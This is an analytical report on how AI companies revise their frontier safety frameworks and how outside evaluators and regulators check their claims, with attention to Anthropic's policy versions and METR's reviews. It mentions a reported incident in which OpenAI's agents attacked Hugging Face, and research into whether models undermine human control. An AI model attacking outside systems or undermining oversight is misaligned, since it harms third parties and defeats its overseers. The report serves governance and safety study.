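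The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on paper. Under Measure 1.3, every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why, whether or not the change is material. Companies must also assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do this every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined the framework. Checking adherence is useful because a company that has broken its own rule has a motive to change the rule. But the Code entitles the public only to a summary of the framework, so readers may never see the changelog.

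Companies add their own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, which closes the 30-day gap. Anthropic sets no date for the next revision, but about once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

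OpenAI reviews its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Its Safety Advisory Group advises on any proposed change, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least yearly. The framework's wording on adequacy and adherence closely follows the EU Code's.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs an outsider's approval to weaken a commitment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an outside check, but the board only has to consult it.

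### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has the longest public record of revisions.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Required stricter safeguards once a model passed certain levels of ability |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold, and doubled the time allowed between full assessments to six months |
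| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold, and stated that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
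| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrote the AI research threshold again, and changed the rules on redaction and internal access |

Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest.

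The early versions relied on AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. It also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time its models reached the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, explaining that models don't reach the thresholds for different risks together.

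Version 2.0 came with an unusually frank account of where Anthropic had fallen short in the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer. In response, Anthropic began tracking elicitation gaps systematically. It addressed the other two problems by changing the rules, extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed buffer.

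Anthropic gave plausible reasons for the change. It said that the three-month deadline had led teams to test often instead of well, and that nobody could yet predict the right size for a buffer. The three-day delay was also trivial. Still, readers could weigh those reasons properly only because Anthropic had admitted to the shortfalls.

The changes in version 2.2 were small, but their timing was awkward. The third level's security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to protect against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasonably argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, which is more likely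 to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. But Anthropic didn't state in the changelog whether it could have met the earlier standard, which a sceptical reader would most want to know.

Small revisions are also easier to check than large ones. Anthropic's list of versions has marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but 3.0 has only a changelog of two sentences and a link to a blog post. Because the old and new texts are entirely different, a table matching each old commitment with its replacement, or marking it as dropped, would have helped more than a marked-up comparison.

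### From required safeguards to arguments for safety

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that with a list of steps the company plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

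The two lists can differ greatly. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, get better than its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, and report on progress. Because the plan describes work rather than a result, Anthropic could complete it and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

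The phrase "strong argument" reflects the other main change. Anthropic had found that listing the exact controls for future models was too rigid, so the policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue. It also doesn't fix in advance the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic admits that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

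The first Risk Report under the new policy was an early trial of this approach and relied on the survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion about automated research, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. The policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model when a reviewer finds the company's argument too weak, so publishing the review is the main sanction.

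Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the previous version, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to describe the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later, with only a much higher threshold for automated research.

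The duty attached to the old threshold remains in another form. Risk Reports must discuss misalignment for every model they cover, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic had already begun writing such reports voluntarily. Readers probably gained more from the regular analysis than they lost with the threshold, but they did lose a clear public answer to whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

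### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: preset thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND's strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that standard unachievable at present and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

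Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the fourth and fifth levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because easy definitions would have defeated the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, since a company that only wanted to look consistent would have found them more convenient than a public retreat.

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. This argument is weaker as a justification for the timing of the change, because Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up a commitment because it expected the commitment to become harmful later.

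Some conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in developing a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of safety, delaying if necessary. But Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither commitment requires a delay in the more likely case of a close race in which some competitors are careless.

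GovAI gave the new version qualified support and hopes other companies will copy the Risk Reports but not the retreat. It thinks whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken a promise others relied on. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document.

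Anthropic had warned that it would revise the policy, but a reader in 2024 would have expected changes to thresholds and safeguards, not the withdrawal of the central commitment. Readers should now assume that any promise in a voluntary framework lasts only until the next version. A notice period would make such promises more dependable. If a company had to announce a weaker commitment 90 days before it took effect, people who relied on the old one would have time to object or change their plans, and the company couldn't weaken a rule in the week before a release.

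### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on manipulation

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks with capability thresholds. It planned to address persuasion instead through its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on uses such as political campaigning.

OpenAI released o3 the next day, so the timing of the change was suspicious. The old framework would have required a persuasion rating for o3, but it probably wouldn't have blocked the release. OpenAI had rated the earlier o1 "medium" for persuasion, and the old framework let it deploy models at that level.

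Google DeepMind expanded its commitments in September 2025. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended the company's safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. Google DeepMind may have updated the framework since, so anyone citing these provisions should check the latest version.

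OpenAI now has to address manipulation in Europe because the EU Code lists it among the risks that companies must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework therefore covers manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The law can thus require a company to address a risk that it dropped from its voluntary framework, but the new commitment may be weaker.

OpenAI's 2025 revision also contains an early version of Anthropic's argument about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Readers can check more under this approach than under Anthropic's,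 because the original requirements stay in the document and OpenAI must announce any departure from them.

### How to tell a better measurement from a lower bar

Almost every company presents revisions to its framework as improvements, and often they are. In his review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants the bar for changing a rule to be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold it sets. He expects companies to alter or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model looks dangerous without technically crossing a threshold.

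A reader can check a particular revision in five steps:

1. List every change, using the old and new texts instead of the company's summary.
2. Read the stated reason, and ask whether it explains each change on the list.
3. Apply the old rule and the new rule to the last model the company tested.
4. Find out who approved the change.
5. Check whether it came just before a release, or a decision, that the old rule would have affected.

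The third step is usually the most revealing. If the old and new rules give the same answer, the change may just be a clarification. If only the old rule would have required stronger safeguards, the company needs a very good reason for the change.

A single revision can tighten a rule in one respect and loosen it in another, so it helps to list the changes separately. For example, in February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered weapons merely comparable to COVID-19, which makes it stricter. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists through the whole process, from design to deployment. A model that greatly helped a team with one difficult step could have crossed the February threshold but not the May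 one. Mowshowitz considers the new scenario a reasonable main concern but worries about looking only at that route.

### The test applied to Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice between February and July 2026.

| | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one | Models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress |
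| Normal rate of progress | The rate from 2018 to 2024 | Both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it |
| Cause | The model | Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling |
| Extra condition | None | The trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress |
| Future progress | Depends on what a model "could" do | Counts if Anthropic expects the doubling |

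Anthropic explained the July change by describing a case that the old wording hadn't settled. If progress from other sources is slowing and AI tools only make up the difference, progress is much faster than it would be without AI, but it isn't speeding up. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself. That reason explains the extra condition well but doesn't fully explain the new comparison rate.

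The comparison rate could make a large difference. As a hypothetical example, suppose the rate of progress averaged 1 from 2018 to 2024, and more staff and computing power later raised it to 1.3 without significant help from AI. The February threshold would be 2. The July threshold would be 2.6, twice the fastest rate seen without AI. Any speed-up that Anthropic attributes to causes other than AI therefore raises the July threshold.

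*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August Risk Report as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was also fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from sources other than AI, but thought its models were a key factor in the faster progress since then.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the same section. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

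The result was extremely close under the July rule. The models might have crossed the February rule's threshold if progress during its fixed comparison period was slower than the rate behind METR's figure. But the February rule was about what "a model" could do, so a speed-up with other causes might not have counted under it either. Outsiders can't settle this without the private data.

On the day of METR's review, AP (2026) reported that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This figure also doesn't settle the question, because neither version of the rule compares progress with the year before.

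The board had to approve the July change after consulting the trust, so the change received the usual internal scrutiny but no outside approval. It took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the August report, which is close enough to raise the question of motive.

But the old rule wouldn't have blocked a release, because neither version requires Anthropic to stop when it crosses the threshold. Crossing it would have made an external review compulsory if the report was significantly redacted, and METR reviewed the relevant section anyway. Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the threshold, apart from the publicity. It was also open about the change. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold in a section on policy changes, before the risk assessments.

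On 10 November, four months after the rule changed, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the new threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It is therefore unlikely that the company rewrote the rule to avoid ever meeting it. The July version probably describes the danger Anthropic has in mind more accurately, while setting a somewhat higher bar for declaring that the danger has arrived.

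The announcement was less satisfactory. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and in the filing Anthropic didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them. The day before, Anthropic had written in the model report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress. But a reader who saw only the report would have got the wrong impression, so a company should record a decision like this on the same page as the policy.

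### Commitments made outside the framework

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause went further than the policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

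Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit, but doesn't commit the company to this particular pause or set a condition for ending it. The rules for changing the policy therefore don't cover the pause, so Anthropic could end it without a board vote or a changelog entry. If the company wants outsiders to rely on the pause, it should add the pause to the policy and state what evidence would justify resuming releases.

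## How outside researchers can check published methods and results

Anyone can check whether a company published what it promised, but checking whether the results are right requires more access, and the company usually decides who gets it.

| What the researcher has | What this can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether a report contains what the framework promises and agrees with the company's other documents | Whether the company ran the tests as described |
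| The released model | Whether a score on an open benchmark is roughly repeatable | What the model can do without its safeguards, or its scores on private tests |
| Special test versions | Whether safeguards or weak elicitation hid an ability | How the company weighed the result, or which of its own tests it left out |
| Internal evidence and staff | Whether the evidence supports the published conclusion | Whether the company showed the reviewer everything |
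| Legal powers | Whether the company's account is accurate, even if it would rather not share the evidence | Problems that neither the company nor the regulator has thought to look for |

### Checks that need only documents

A researcher can list the commitments in a framework and mark which ones the model report meets, or grade the report with a checklist such as STREAM. Researchers can also compare documents about the same model. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model report that five staff answers were higher at first, so anyone who read both documents could see that the unanimous result came after a follow-up.

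Published details of a test can also reveal weak elicitation. In one task in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1, people had two to three hours to work on designing RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A million tokens from the closely related Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50, far less than several hours of a specialist's time. A reader can reasonably ask Anthropic to try a larger budget, though these details don't show that the model would have done better with one.

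Other researchers grade the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. In an invented example with two equally weighted criteria, one company scores 80% and 10%, and another scores 20% and 60%. Their averages are 45% and 40%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 70%. For the real frameworks, this combined score was 54%.

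| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including audits and transparency | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. This is encouraging because a company can copy another's audit arrangements without solving a scientific problem. Analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, has the lowest combined score. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

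These grades measure what companies promise, so a company could raise its score by publishing a better framework and then ignoring it. A company that reports its tests well without having promised to would get no credit. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can easily dispute individual judgements or recalculate the result with less weight on a given criterion.

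The scores also go out of date when a company revises its framework. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 34% score is for a version that is no longer in force.

### Re-running tests on the released model

Once a model is public, outsiders can run open benchmarks on it and compare their scores with the developer's. This checks only part of the safety testing. In the model reports that Epoch AI examined, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some of those benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat them all.

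A difference between two scores can have innocent causes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing time. OpenAI had also used a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290) and had changed the model before releasing it. The lower score didn't prove the first one false, but it showed that 25% was a poor guide to how well the model would perform for customers.

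FrontierMath isn't a safety test, but the same differences arise in safety testing. For example, SecureBio's score for o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test was lower, probably because SecureBio used a harder answer format.

On biology questions, safeguards can also make an outside researcher's score differ from the developer's. If the developer tested a version that never refuses, an outsider who tests the public version and counts its refusals as wrong answers will get a lower score and might accuse the developer of exaggerating.

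If an outside researcher gets a lower score than the developer reported, that is weak evidence against the developer, because the researcher may have had less computing time, worse prompts or a model that refused. A higher score is much more informative. If a researcher with ordinary access gets 75% where the developer reported 60%, and contamination doesn't explain the difference, the developer probably didn't bring out the model's full ability.

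Public access also has practical limits. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that limits on how fast users can send requests may leave an outsider with too few runs for a reliable result. Developers also replace models, so outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the old version available. With public access, outsiders also can't run the test until the model is already in use.

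### A vocabulary for special access

Some outside evaluators get access to models before release, often to versions the public never sees. "Had access" tells readers very little, so Charnock and colleagues describe access in three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. The evaluator may also get a version that doesn't refuse requests, with the separate safety filters switched off. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each next token. White-box access covers everything, including the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it.

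The probabilities are useful because they can replace many repeated runs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who can only watch it answer would need about 323 attempts to estimate that chance to within five percentage points:

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read the figure from them if the model answers immediately. If the model reasons at length first, the evaluator still has to run it many times, because each line of reasoning may lead to a different answer.

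Information about the model, such as its training data, its safeguards and the company's own test results, helps an evaluator find gaps in the company's testing and check its claims. Evaluators also need enough time to use this information. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some evaluations last more than 20 working days. The extra time lets evaluators design new tests and fix faulty ones.

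Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels and match them to the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
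| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model that is significantly more capable | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A dramatic jump in ability, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

The match is their interpretation, and the AI Office could decide differently. If they are right, a company could offer black-box access with very little information and still meet a standard called "best practice".

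Real arrangements don't always fit one level. A reviewer might read extensive internal evidence without running any tests, while a biology evaluator might run hundreds of questions and learn almost nothing about how the model was trained. Reporting the three parts separately, with dates, is more informative.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can study the safety filters learns how to get past them, and a leak could help attackers. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with technical controls, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already allow outside assessments voluntarily. This last argument is weak because a company that offers a week of black-box testing shows only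 that it finds that much access worthwhile, which is little evidence about the drawbacks of white-box access.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Reviewers need a company's internal evidence to see how it reached its conclusion, because a test of the model can't show this. Anthropic has set rules for outside review of its Risk Reports, which it describes as an experiment.

A review is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached the threshold, but the declaration was about the company's overall progress and not a particular model, so it's unclear whether the first condition applies. Anthropic should say whether the rule applies in its next Risk Report, which is due by February 2027.

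Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

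Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, and rules out teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. This requirement is sensible but hard to satisfy in full, because even a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic needs the company's cooperation to review its next model.

Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

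The review has less influence because the reviewers' comments will usually arrive after the main decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before sending it to the board and the trust, and the reviewers get it within a week of that. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later.

GovAI criticised the narrow conditions for a compulsory review and wrote that Anthropic would in the meantime be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations do this work. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to use them.

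### The yearly check on procedure

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the procedures in its policy, but not whether the company's conclusions were right.

The shortfalls that Anthropic found in its first year under its safety policy show the difference. A procedural reviewer could easily have caught the tests that finished three days late. The reviewer could just as easily have noticed that the company replaced the autonomy-testing tasks named in the policy without first updating it, although Anthropic considered the wording ambiguous. But a procedural review would not assess whether the new tasks were better, as Anthropic believed, because that is a scientific question.

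The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the yearly review, and the company's update log up to May 2026 includes no findings from one. If Anthropic published even a list of the procedures checked and the result for each, outsiders could see how thorough the review was.

### What METR's review found

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research illustrates what internal evidence adds. METR rated the main claims separately, so readers can see where it disagreed.

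| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 isn't close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

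METR called a problem "significant" if it created real uncertainty but didn't overturn the report's main conclusion. It reserved "critical" for problems that would overturn it, and didn't use that label.

METR was uncertain about the second claim because a model might greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it. Both objections are about reasoning, so a careful reader of the public report could have raised them.

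Other findings depended on private evidence. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, which were headed "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought such wording could nudge staff towards reassuring answers. METR also learned from the correspondence that Anthropic had counted the one person who never directly answered the main question among those who thought the model fell short. METR considered this a significant problem with how the company had presented its evidence.

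Anthropic was expected to correct the count, so METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that allowed for the planned changes. METR (2026) had done the same with the sabotage report in March. Publishing both is good practice, because if only the second had appeared, readers wouldn't have known that the review had led to a correction.

A thorough review of one model can easily be published after the company has moved on to the next. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

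### Working inside the company

In autumn 2026, companies began to promise outside researchers greater access. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

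The first details suggest that each organisation will look at a particular part of OpenAI's work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to find out how well they detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce plans to inform the public as well as the company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring this behaviour out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This will let readers distinguish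 problems that Apollo Research looked for and didn't find from those it had no chance to look for.

Both arrangements are more limited than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and the questions they will study, but concluded that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. He hopes the pilot is a step towards the fuller version.

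OpenAI deserves some credit for starting with a narrow scope that the evaluators can describe publicly. But the pilot shouldn't count as delivering employee-level access unless the evaluators confirm they had it.

### What reviewers may still miss

Even a well-informed reviewer can miss a problem that the company hasn't noticed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held about 133 million conversations with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off. Its February report hadn't covered the platforms where these conversations took place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist.

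METR's review couldn't reasonably have caught this failure, because it covered only the section on automated research. The failure shows why it is risky to treat a review of one section as approval of the whole report. Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip, so reviewers may also need a way to hear from contractors and suppliers.

When a company sets the terms, a reviewer may see only part of what happened. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided only one week of data on the agents' activity. Representative Casar's office argued in another letter that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute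 for making the evidence public. It added that the investigators themselves couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

These letters come from critics of OpenAI, and the claim about dictated terms is second-hand. Limits of this kind restrict what can be concluded from the findings, but they don't make the findings wrong. An investigator with one week of data can establish what the agents did that week, but can't rule out similar activity before or after it.

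Readers also can't tell whether information omitted for confidentiality would have changed the conclusion, but a short statement from the evaluator can help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

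### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the documents mean. During its earlier review of the sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. If staff think answering such questions could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, whatever their formal rights.

This concern became prominent on 1 October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

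The three gave different accounts of the reasons:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it.
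- Balesni said he believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. In their joint letter, they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and warned that the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak.

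OpenAI rejects this account. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

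Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard both concern the handling of information, which fits OpenAI's general description. But only Korbak's account connects a dismissal directly to contact with an evaluator, and OpenAI hasn't said what he did wrong. The company could protect confidential details and still publish the rule he broke, so that other employees would know what they may tell an evaluator.

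The three people dismissed feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four organisations in the November pilot. The pilot's rules include a section on discussions with employees, which will matter more if staff have become cautious.

Companies can reduce this problem by writing protections for employees into their frameworks. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Neither promise clearly covers an employee who gives an evaluator too much information in good faith. A written list of what staff may share would help them more.

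### What regulators can demand

A regulator can get information without relying on the company's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a company's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If that isn't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This access could go well beyond what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a risk, so outside research could lead to an official investigation.

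These powers would let the AI Office check claims that other outsiders have to take on trust. The office could rerun the questions behind the sample answers in a company's full Model Report on the same version of the model, and ask for the complete records if the answers didn't match. It could also ask for tests that the company ran but never mentioned.

A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

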